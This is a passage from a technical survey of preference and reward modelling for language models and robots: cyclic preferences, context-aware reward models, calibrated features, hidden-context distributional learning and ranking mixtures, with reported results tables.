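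| Preference model and training | AlpacaEval, Gemma-based | Arena-Hard, Gemma-based | AlpacaEval, Llama-based | Arena-Hard, Llama-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary self-play | 40.08 | 40.9 | 40.56 | 43.7 |
| GPM, ordinary self-play | 40.25 | 42.1 | 41.14 | 41.2 |
| HRC, ordinary self-play | 43.00 | 43.6 | 40.62 | 44.6 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.75 | 46.8 | 41.90 | 44.7 |

HRC with DSPPO comes first in every column. The gains are large with the Gemma-based preference model and small with the Llama-based one, even though the latter is far more accurate on both reward benchmarks. AI judges decided all these results. On 500 AlpacaEval pairs, the judge agreed with a single human annotator 88% of the time.

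The weights in DSPPO make it hard to attribute these gains to cycles. Huang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives the reward part weights of 2, 1.71 and 1.58 over the three rounds, and the arrow part weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. The first round therefore ignores the arrows, yet after it the policy trained with the Gemma-based HRC already had a corrected win rate of 40.33%, compared with 37.35% for Bradley–Terry.

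They also tried λ = 2 with the Llama-based model, which makes the arrow part's weight negative in all three rounds. The policy was therefore trained against whatever the arrows had learned, including any cycles, yet it still reached a win rate of 40.15%, compared with 40.62% when both parts had full weight throughout. The reward part had a higher weight in the λ = 2 run, which may have offset some of the harm. Still, if cyclic preferences were important for these win rates, reversing them should have lowered the result by more than half a point.

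HRC's reward may be better than an ordinary one because it was trained alongside the arrows. The arrows could account for labels that fit no ranking, so that those labels distort the reward less. In that case, the best use of a cyclic term would be to fit it during training and then discard it. Scoring RewardBench 2 with HRC's reward alone would test this, but Huang and colleagues report only the combined score.

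## Utilities that depend on a stated priority or an observed situation

A model can do without a learned term for the rival option if the data record what decided each judgment. For instance, ordinary scores could have fitted Zhang and colleagues' cyclic datasets if the model had also received the criterion behind each label. Researchers have built two kinds of model on this idea. A context-aware reward model takes a written statement of the context, such as "the user is a doctor", as input along with the prompt and the response. A model with calibrated features uses observations of the situation, such as how hot a stove is, to adjust how much each feature counts.

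### Utility given an intent

Many comparisons have no right answer until someone says what the user wants. The better reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the better reply to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, think this is true of most comparisons in preference datasets. If they are right, this would help explain why annotators sometimes agree with each other only about 65% of the time.

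In some models, utility depends on the user's intent instead of the prompt. If the intent is c, the chance that response x beats response y is σ(u(x; c) − u(y; c)), the same formula as for any other context. The prompt expresses only part of the intent, so an annotator who sees only the prompt has to guess the rest. Extra text can narrow the range of possible intents. Developers of many commercial chatbots already supply such text in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation starts.

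When the prompt leaves several contexts open, Pitis and colleagues define a response's utility as its average over those contexts, weighted by how likely each one is. The judge who averaged accuracy, warmth and brevity decided between replies A, B and C in this way. Averaging gives each response a single number, so the resulting preferences cannot form a cycle.

### Two sources of error

A system that works in two steps, first inferring the context and then predicting the preference, can go wrong at either step. Let Δ_c be the true utility gap between x and y in the true context c, and let D_c be the gap that the model predicts for that context. If the system infers context k instead, it predicts D_k. The bound on its error takes three lines:

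1. The error is |Δ_c − D_k|.
2. Subtracting and adding D_c turns this into |(Δ_c − D_c) + (D_c − D_k)|.
3. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so |Δ_c − D_k| ≤ |Δ_c − D_c| + |D_c − D_k|.

The term |Δ_c − D_c| is the error that would remain if the system were given the right context, c. The term |D_c − D_k| is the change in the model's prediction caused by inferring the wrong context, k.

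Suppose the user cares about accuracy, on which A leads B by 3 points. The model predicts a gap of 2.5 for accuracy and −1.8 for warmth. If the system wrongly infers that the user cares about warmth, its error is 4.8, of which 0.5 comes from predicting the accuracy gap and 4.3 from inferring the wrong priority. Confusing warmth with brevity would do much less harm, because B leads A on both and the system would still pick the right reply.

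For a prompt that leaves several contexts open, the bound becomes

Σ_c p(c) |Δ_c − D_c| + Σ_c |D_c| |p(c) − q(c)|,

where p(c) is the true probability of context c and q(c) is the system's estimate. If 70% of the users who send a prompt want accuracy and 30% want warmth, A's average lead over B is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5. A system that knows both gaps exactly but puts the shares at 40% and 60% predicts an average lead of zero, so it treats the replies as equal when A should win 82% of the time.

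The bound does not show that splitting the problem makes it easier. Pitis and colleagues illustrate this with two extremes. Without a context, all the difficulty lies in prediction. If the context is "the preferred response is A", prediction is trivial, but inferring the context is as hard as the original problem. They expect a gradual trade-off between these extremes, and argue that there are probably far fewer useful contexts than possible responses. If so, annotators might contribute more by writing down what a user wants than by ranking more responses, but only if the reward model can apply a context it is given.

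### Data in which only the context decides

Most preference data are a poor test of whether a reward model can use a stated criterion. In Preference Bench, where comparisons come with written criteria, one response was usually better under any criterion. The reward model that Pitis and colleagues started from chose correctly 89.4% of the time without seeing the criterion and 91.5% of the time with it.

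Pitis and colleagues therefore built the reasonable preference reversal (RPR) datasets, in which a change of context always flips the label. They took 42,000 prompts without a single correct answer from UltraFeedback and used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, for the rest of the work:

1. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria that reasonable people might hold and two good responses, each better on one criterion.
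2. It checked the results and rejected those that failed.
3. For each remaining criterion, it wrote a scenario, a short description of a situation that implies the criterion without stating it.
4. It checked again whether the scenario made the intended response the better one.

One prompt requests an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza and has two criteria, each paired with a scenario. The first criterion calls for verified nutritional facts and history, and its scenario is a student finishing a project for a nutrition class. The second calls for the economic effect on the food industry, and its scenario is a student preparing for a business competition. One of the two essays covers vitamin C and the origins of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains.

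After filtering, 11,167 prompts remained, 10,167 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each prompt has two contexts, which gives just over 22,000 labelled comparisons in the criteria version and as many in the scenarios version. A model that ignores the context should get half of the comparisons right, and without the context every model scored between 49% and 52%. Pitis and colleagues judged 100 comparisons from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

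They then fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 comparisons: 10,167 from each version of RPR and 13,333 from UltraFeedback with a generic context such as "Overall quality". The table gives accuracy in percent when the models receive the context. The fine-tuned model was not trained on Multifaceted Bench, another synthetic dataset in which the system prompt determines which response is better.

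| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 86.7 | 74.9 | 67.9 |
| Fine-tuned on RPR and UltraFeedback | 98.5 | 96.2 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuned on comparisons with criteria but no built-in reversals | 90.8 | 79.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5 | 81.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 64.0 |

The third row shows that adding criteria to the training data is not enough. That model was trained on 40,000 comparisons from the collection behind Preference Bench, where the criterion rarely changes which response is preferred. It improved a little on RPR and got worse on Multifaceted Bench. When the preference reverses with the criterion, the model can predict the label only by using the context.

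The 98.5% is still a generous measure of how well the model applies a priority. GPT-4 Turbo generated both the training and test comparisons and wrote each response to satisfy one of the criteria. Often the model only has to recognise which response belongs to which criterion, and in the pineapple example the word "economic" reveals the match. The instructions to GPT-4 Turbo also ruled out pairs of direct opposites, such as conciseness and detail, so the dataset is a weak test of directly conflicting priorities. Scenarios do not name the criterion, which may be why the base model did 12 points worse on them.

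The models also date from 2024, and the labels came from a language model. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a later test of steerable reward models, found lower accuracy, at most 75% when the models received a user's full context, even though that context was enough to determine every answer.

### Instructions that models ignored

Pitis and colleagues also tested contexts that should override a model's usual judgments of quality. In one, they told the model that the user was looking for bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would reverse its usual judgments, so if it normally agreed with 77% of the labels, it should now agree with 23%. The table compares this target with the actual agreement, in percent.

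| Model | Chatbot Arena, target | Chatbot Arena, observed | Preference Bench, target | Preference Bench, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 22.4 | 64.8 | 10.6 | 50.5 |
| Fine-tuned model | 22.8 | 51.8 | 8.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 22.2 | 35.2 | 8.4 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28.0 | 39.3 | 14.6 | 30.9 |

The base model kept choosing the better response in most of the Chatbot Arena comparisons. Fine-tuning helped, but the fine-tuned model still did much worse on Chatbot Arena than the two larger models it had beaten on RPR, so accuracy on one kind of context does not guarantee that a model will follow another. The gap is probably because both responses to an RPR prompt are good, so the model never has to prefer a bad one during training.

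A second instruction described a game in which responses should make no sense and ratings should be random, so agreement with the original labels should fall to 50%. On Preference Bench, the base model still agreed with 80.8% of the labels and the fine-tuned model with 54.2%. This test is harder to interpret, because a model that took the request for nonsense literally would prefer the less sensible response. Llama 3 70B Instruct agreed with only 28.9% of the labels, which suggests that it took the request literally.

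### When the system has to infer the context

Pitis and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons made by Chatbot Arena users, with no record of what each user wanted. They had GPT-4 Turbo read the prompt and both responses and write the criterion that the user had most likely applied. This raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.1% for the fine-tuned model and from 77.6% to 79.3% for the base model, which is worse at using contexts. When GPT-4 Turbo also saw which response the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9% for the fine-tuned model and 85.9% for the base model.

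Under the bound, a model that applies contexts well still gains little from them if they are wrong. But the 90.9% overstates what a perfect guess would achieve, because someone who knows the answer can write a criterion that describes the chosen response, which is close to the extreme case of "the preferred response is A".

A user's general tastes may be easier to infer, since they stay the same across prompts. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles of imaginary users and kept five that disagreed with each other often enough. One of these users likes precise, factual answers without padding, and another likes stories and metaphors. GPT-4 Turbo then labelled the RPR test set as each user would. Separately, it wrote a new profile of each user from 2 to 32 of their choices on other prompts. The fine-tuned reward model used this inferred profile to predict the user's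 choices on the test set.

| Profile given to the reward model | Average accuracy | User 3 (likes stories) | User 5 (likes practicality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 31.3% | 53.0% |
| Inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% | 55.5% | 57.1% |
| Inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% | 66.9% | 60.1% |
| Inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% | 76.4% | 60.5% |
| The original profile | 80.3% | 81.5% | 67.2% |

On average, 32 choices recovered about 85% of the benefit of the original profile. The gain was largest for users whose tastes differed from the model's defaults. Without a profile, the model predicted user 3's choices much worse than a coin flip would. For user 5, going from 8 choices to 32 made almost no difference. The results from two choices depended heavily on which two they were, and their average has an estimated error of about 5 percentage points.

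GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original profiles, made the choices and inferred the new profiles, so real users will probably be harder to summarise. Even so, it reached only 73.8% when it scored the responses itself with the original profiles, less than the fine-tuned model. This may be because it had made the choices by reasoning about both responses side by side, but in the test it rated each one separately and had to break ties at random.

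Other systems give the reward model the user's past comparisons instead of a written profile. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses example comparisons this way to convey a shared criterion. But a model can benefit from such examples without learning what the user prefers. In *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues reversed the labels on a user's past comparisons, so that they described someone with the opposite tastes. The models kept 86% of the predictions they had originally got right. They were still using the examples, since removing them cut accuracy on the training data from 97% to 48% in one case. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts such as the topics of a user's earlier questions.

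That shortcut cannot explain the result for inferred profiles. All five users judged the same small sets of comparisons, so only their labels could tell GPT-4 Turbo who was who. The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose also makes the labels count. For each past comparison, their method changes a small part of the reward model's weights in a direction that favours the chosen response over the rejected one. If k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of those two responses, the change is

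η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where v is a learned direction associated with high reward and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels flips the sign of the whole change. They report accuracy gains of up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.

### Features whose importance depends on the situation

A robot in a kitchen can often observe the context without being told. Its arm may pass right over a stove that is off, but should keep its distance from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, point out that the person cares about safety relative to speed just as much in both cases, but distance from the stove matters more for safety when the stove is hot. Learning a new utility for every stove temperature would discard what the robot already knows about this person.

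Their model therefore separates the effect of the situation from the trade-off between features:

u(x; c) = Σ w_k g_k(x; c).

The calibrated feature g_k(x; c) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well option x does on feature k in situation c. If the stove is off, every position should get the same calibrated value for stove distance, so the feature cancels out of any comparison. The weight w_k sets how much the feature matters relative to the others, and it does not change with the situation. The situation gradually changes how much a feature affects a comparison, whereas in Bower and Balzano's model the two options being compared determine which features count.

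*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* models differences between people with the opposite split, where everyone shares the same features and the weights vary by user. The two approaches could be combined, because a new user with different priorities needs new weights w_k but may be able to reuse the calibrated features.

Ordinary comparisons would be an inefficient way to learn both parts, since someone who prefers one state to another may be reacting to any of the features. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues fit the model in two stages:

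1. They show the person two states of the kitchen and ask in which one the robot better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person picks one or answers that they are equal. A small neural network for that feature learns from these answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, using g_k as the utility.
2. They freeze the networks and ask which of two states the person prefers overall. These answers determine the weights w_k. With three features, there are only three numbers to learn.

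The two states in the first stage can differ in context as well as in position. One question compares an empty coffee mug near the laptop with a full one near the laptop, and the person would normally pick the empty one. Koch and colleagues' theory relies on the same kind of comparison across situations. Answers of "equal" are just as useful, because the network learns from them where a feature stops mattering. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave these answers ten times the weight of the others when training the networks.

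*Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, a forerunner of the method, has people compare examples and also say which features of an example they like. The method extends the question about a feature to cover the feature's context.

### Simulated users and a small study

The simulations use a robot arm that carries a block, a cup or a utensil over a table. Each task has three features, such as the distance from the stove and the angle of the cup, and two properties of the situation that can change the features' importance, such as stove heat and how full the cup is. The robot is not told which of the 23 numbers describing a state are relevant context.

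Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared their method with networks that learn a shared representation from ordinary comparisons by one or more simulated users. Each method first received 100 answers if the situation affected one feature and 300 if it affected all three. It then had to learn the preferences of ten new users from a few comparisons per user. The table gives the share of new comparisons predicted correctly, averaged over the tasks.

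| Features affected by the situation | New comparisons per user | Calibrated features | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 80.1% | 68.3% |
| One | 10 | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| All three | 5 | 80.3% | 73.7% |
| All three | 10 | 83.2% | 75.8% |

The largest gain in any single test was 14.9 percentage points. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also report that calibrated features need a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy. This excludes the 100 or 300 answers given in advance, so the reduction is largest when the robot can reuse the features for many tasks or users.

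The simulated users suited the method because their utilities were weighted sums of calibrated features, as the model assumes, and each affected feature depended on only one property of the situation. When one feature was affected, that feature was also specified to the method, which used all 100 questions on it. The method's advantage shrank when it divided its questions among three features.

Even under these conditions, the networks did not fully learn the method's motivating example, that distance from the stove is irrelevant when the stove is off. The simulation drew stove heat at random from a continuous range, so it almost never produced a stove that was completely off. A later paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), addresses a related problem in learning from demonstrations. Its robot detects which features a person has not demonstrated well enough,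 explains the gap in words and asks for demonstrations that fill it. This recovered people's preferences better than random questions did.

Twelve people also taught calibrated features for a robot that carries utensils. They answered 100 questions about its distance from a person and 100 about its distance from the stove, which took roughly ten minutes per feature. Each participant then inspected four unlabelled models: the original feature and versions trained on their first 25, first 50 and all 100 answers. They rated each from 4 to 28 on how well it matched their preferences.

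| Answers used for training | Average rating | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Fifty answers gave significantly better results than 25, but another 50 added little. The participants disagreed about what the robot should do. Six of the twelve said that sharper utensils should stay further from the person, and the others described five variations on this rule. One participant wanted the robot to avoid the space above the stove even when it was off. A robot that learned its calibrated features from a crowd would start with a reasonable guess but still be wrong for many individuals.

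The study tested only the first stage. Participants did not teach the robot their overall trade-offs, nobody checked whether it could predict their choices between new states, and no participant rated a model from a competing method. Participants also knew in advance which property of the situation they would teach. The study is therefore good evidence that people can answer questions about one feature at a time, but the evidence that this approach requires fewer comparisons comes from the simulations.

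### When recording the context removes a cycle

In both designs, a cycle can only appear when preferences from different contexts are combined. Take three positions for the robot's hand, with distances on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Position | Distance from the stove | Distance from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose both features have a weight of 5. When the stove is hot and the cup is empty, only the stove matters, so people prefer A to B and B to C, each 88% of the time. When the stove is off and the cup is full, only the laptop matters, and people prefer C to A 98% of the time. If the dataset records these three preferences but not the stove's heat or the cup's fullness, they form a cycle. If each pair is judged equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit would rank C first, and a robot that used these scores near a hot stove would choose C, the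 position closest to the stove. Calibrated features reproduce all three preferences and rank A first when the stove is hot.

A context-aware reward model handles replies A, B and C in the same way if annotators were told to judge one pair on accuracy, another on warmth and the last on brevity. With the guideline as input, the model can match all three 95% preferences. This alone does not prove that the guidelines caused the cycle. Each guideline applies to only one pair, so the model could fit any win rates, even if the guidelines were replaced with labels such as "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Testing the explanation requires judgments of all three pairs on accuracy. If the log-odds around that loop do not add up to zero, ordinary scores cannot match the choices exactly, even with the guideline as input. A model trained on many other prompts can also be tested on the missing comparisons,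 because it should have learned from those prompts how a request for accuracy affects preferences.

Which cycles a context can remove depends on how specific it is. A user profile can remove a cycle that comes from pooling people with different tastes, but not one in a single person's choices among three replies to the same prompt, because the profile is the same for all three comparisons and gives them one ranking. Removing that cycle requires a context that changes between comparisons, such as the criterion behind each judgment. A profile is easier to infer than these criteria because it persists from one comparison to the next.

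Someone who always decides by the feature on which two replies differ most may state the same priority, "choose the best reply", for every comparison. A context-aware reward model given that instruction would learn equal scores for A, B and C, as an ordinary reward model would. Calibrated features fail in the same way because they depend on the situation, not on the position being compared against.

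A system can get around this by choosing the context after seeing both options, as GPT-4 Turbo did when it wrote criteria for the Chatbot Arena comparisons. It might choose accuracy for A and B, warmth for B and C, and brevity for C and A. The reward model would then apply each criterion consistently, but the system as a whole would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The datasets Pitis and colleagues used for these tests can't be used to measure how often this happens, because detecting a cycle takes at least three responses to the same prompt and each comparison includes only two.

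## Utilities that depend on a context nobody recorded

Most preference datasets do not record who the judge was or what the judge cared about. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes its replies slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money. The student's income is a hidden context. The same problem arises when a developer merges data from annotators who followed different instructions.

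### What a single score does with hidden context

Suppose each judge picks the option with the higher utility u(x; z), where z is the hidden context. The data then contain only win rates averaged over z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the others.

This follows because the fit matches each option's predicted win total to its observed total. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its predicted total is higher. The option with more wins must therefore get the higher score. The theorem assumes that annotators judge every pair equally often.

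Borda count and average utility can disagree, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues:

| Option | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| G | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| H | Always 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

F beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, and G beats H 90% of the time. All three majorities agree with the averages, so there is no cycle. But G beats H so often that it has the most wins overall, and the fitted scores are about 1.2 for G, 1.0 for F and 0 for H. A policy trained on these scores would favour G, although F is worth more than twice as much on average.

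The Borda count depends on how many options an option beats in each context, not by how much, so F's utility of 10 counts no more than a 4 would. That hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. The two rankings agree if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option's utility, so disagreements come from contexts that affect some options more than others.

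An option's Borda count also depends on which other options are in the dataset. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. One type values the first response at 6 and the second at 1, while the other type values them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average and wins slightly more than half of their direct comparisons. If a third response that both types value at 2 is added, the first response beats it 86% of the time and the second only 63%. The first response then has the higher Borda count, although neither type values the original two responses any differently. An annotator who wants F to come first could exploit this dependence by voting for H over G even if they prefer G, which gives G one fewer win.

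### Why comparisons cannot reveal the average

A better method of fitting utilities would not solve this problem in general. Suppose x always has a utility of 0. In one population, y has a utility of 3 for half of the judges and −1 for the rest, so its average is 1. In another, y has a utility of 1 for half and −3 for the rest, so its average is −1. In both populations, y beats x half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average utility.

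The proof assumes that judges never make mistakes within a context. If choices follow the logistic rule instead, y wins 61% of the time in the first population and 39% in the second, which gives the right ranking in both. But noise doesn't always produce the right ranking. Suppose x's utility is 3.3 higher than y's in one context and lower by 2 and by 1 in two others, and the three contexts are equally common. On average x leads by 0.1, yet it wins only 45% of the time, the same as if it trailed by 0.2 in every context.

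### Learning a distribution of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible utilities for each option instead of one number. They test two versions. The first gives each option a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, so that

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ, like σ, turns any number into a probability. The second version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced utility values. Training maximises the probability of the observed choices, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

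The extra parameter can correct the ranking of F, G and H. If F has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 100, while G and H have means of 1.8 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model matches all three win rates to within a percentage point and ranks F first. The ten-value version can also represent a cycle of majorities, for instance with the three lotteries of Koch and colleagues, but the normal version can't, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

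For their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons collected by Anthropic, an AI developer. Annotators had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. The prompts revealed which half each pair came from, so the context was barely hidden. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5, a language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 and the annotators used the same objective, their labels agreed only 63% of the time.

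The spread of the learned distributions revealed the mixture. For the normal version, differences between the options' means accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. The corresponding figures for the ten-value version were 63%, 53% and 41%. A single figure means little because the two versions differ so much on the same data, but both gave their lowest figure for the combined data.

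They then tested whether the reward models preferred a safe response or a jailbroken one, meaning a harmful response to a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary model trained only on helpfulness preferred the jailbroken response in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The next table covers models trained on the combined data. The cautious rule scores a response by its 1st-percentile utility, the value its utility falls below in only 1% of contexts.

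| Model and rule | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, cautious rule | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-value version, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-value version, cautious rule | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions reduced jailbreaks only when combined with the cautious rule. Without that rule, both versions did worse than an ordinary score. Caution makes sense when people disagree about harm, but the same rule would rank F last and might suppress replies about the Pell Grant because students disagree about them.

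Both versions also treat the two utilities in a comparison as independent draws, even though the same judge evaluates both options in the same context. The model may learn that replies A and B are each controversial, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

### Several rankings behind one set of choices

Mixture models keep that information, because each choice comes from a single ranking that covers all the options. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, combine several Bradley–Terry models. Ranking k has its own scores u_k, a weight π_k and a rate of random choice α_k:

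P(x beats y) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(u_k(x) − u_k(y))].

Three rankings with equal weights illustrate how this produces a cycle. In each, the top option scores 2, the middle one 0 and the bottom one −2, and 20% of choices are coin flips.

| Ranking | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| B, C, A | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| C, A, B | 80% | 11% | 80% |
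| Average | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Each ranking is transitive, but the averages form a cycle. A ranking has less influence on the averages when its choices are more random. If the third ranking's choices were all coin flips, A would beat B only 47% of the time, and the majority preferences would follow the order B, A, C.

Chawla and colleagues fit the model by Bayesian inference, with a prior that favours a small number of rankings. The first ranking gets a random share of the total weight, the second gets a random share of what is left, and so on, for up to five rankings. A sampling algorithm draws 16,000 sets of scores, weights and noise rates, and sets that agree better with the prior and the data come up more often.

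Chawla and colleagues mainly study the choices of language models. They asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life) and two did not (which joke is funnier, and which person a self-driving car should sacrifice). The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which had collected answers from the public, so the researchers could also fit the mixture to human choices. They showed each model every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

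### What the test of a single ranking rejects

Before fitting any mixture, Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single set of scores plus noise could explain the choices. The test adapts work by Singh and Davidov:

1. Order the items by Borda count. For every three items, measure how far the top item's win rate against the bottom one falls short of what strong stochastic transitivity requires, and average these shortfalls.
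2. Find the best-fitting rule in which a pair's win rate never falls as the gap between the two Borda counts grows.
3. Simulate 1,000 datasets from this rule and check how often their average shortfall is as large as the observed one.

The test rejected a single set of scores for nearly all combinations of model and task. The result also held when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and presentation order separately, so biases from wording or order are an unlikely cause. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

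The size of the effect varied widely. For a fixed wording and order, the average shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain these choices if the noise is the same for every item. But in Wilcox's model the noise depends on the pair, so choices can violate the strong condition even when every majority follows one ranking. Rejecting the strong condition therefore doesn't establish that the majorities cycle, or that several rankings produced them.

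### How many rankings the mixture finds

The next table gives the effective number of rankings, which accounts for their weights. Two rankings with equal weights count as 2, and a ranking with a tiny weight adds almost nothing. An asterisk marks a fit where the sampling algorithm was unreliable.

| Who made the choices | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
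| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

The human figure of 2.57 comes from three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The first favors saving children and pregnant women. The second favors saving law-abiding people with high-status jobs, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. The ranking fitted to Gemma 4 31B resembles the first human ranking and is unrelated to the third.

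The factual tasks are a reason for caution about reading such rankings as moral outlooks. Denver is third among the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings and 41st in its main one. City sizes aren't a matter of values, so the different rankings in this mixture reflect confusion about Denver.

Mixtures also cannot explain everything the test detected. Eight of the 28 fits to language models produced a single ranking, yet in all eight, strong stochastic transitivity failed more often than the simulations predicted. For OLMo on half-lives, the excess was 7.7 percentage points, one of the largest in the study. Something other than a mixture, such as noise that depends on the pair, must be causing the excess failures.

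To check whether the extra rankings improve predictions, Chawla and colleagues held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted their win rates. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as Bradley–Terry with or without random choice. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Since the table lists several rankings for most models on jokes and city populations too, finding more rankings does not guarantee better predictions. Only the language models were tested on held-out pairs, not the three human rankings.

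In simulations with known rankings, the fit recovered the scores almost perfectly when there was one true ranking (a correlation of 1.00 with the true scores), but less well when there were five (0.95), with most of the error in the rankings that had the least weight. It failed when most choices were random, or when there were many similar rankings. Chawla and colleagues describe recovery as faithful for up to four rankings, but their simulations used one, two, three and five. The estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 in the table are therefore in the range where recovery gets worse, and close to the model's limit of five.

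### Telling a mixture from salience

The fitting formula uses only how often each item beat each other item, or 1,225 win rates for 50 items. It does not use who made each choice, even for the human data, so the 59% weight is a share of choices and may not be a share of people. The fit can separate the rankings only because it assumes each follows the Bradley–Terry model apart from random choices.

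With three options, this assumption rules out very little. Any three win rates within the limit for mixtures fit some mixture of rankings, whatever produced them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The table compares three possible explanations. In the third, every judge compares the two replies on the feature where they differ most, but picks the wrong reply a third of the time.

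| Explanation | Same person changes their answer when asked twice | One person's answers to all three pairs form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups, each with a fixed ranking | Never | Never |
| Each person switches at random between the three rankings for every question | 44% | 33% |
| Everyone goes by the most different feature | 44% | 33% |

If each judge answers only one question, the three explanations produce identical data, so more data of this kind can't distinguish a mixture of rankings from salience that depends on the pair.

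Asking the same people again does separate the groups from the other two explanations. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that the rate at which two different people disagree about a pair, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, is exactly half the persistent disagreement. Persistent disagreement is the variance between people's average answers when one choice counts as +1 and the other as −1. In the table's first row, different people disagree 44% of the time and nobody changes their answer, so persistent disagreement is 0.89. In the other two rows it is zero. The rule assumes that repeated answers are independent, so people must not simply repeat what they remember saying.

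Saravanan and colleagues also show that forcing annotators to choose can hide the fact that some have no preference, and that letting them decline to answer reveals how many. They tested their results only on simulated data.

We can tell the last two rows apart only if the context stays fixed while a person judges all three pairs; repeating questions isn't enough. Someone whose ranking lasts for an afternoon will not produce a cycle when asked about the three pairs in a row, but someone who judges each pair by the feature that differs most will still produce one a third of the time.

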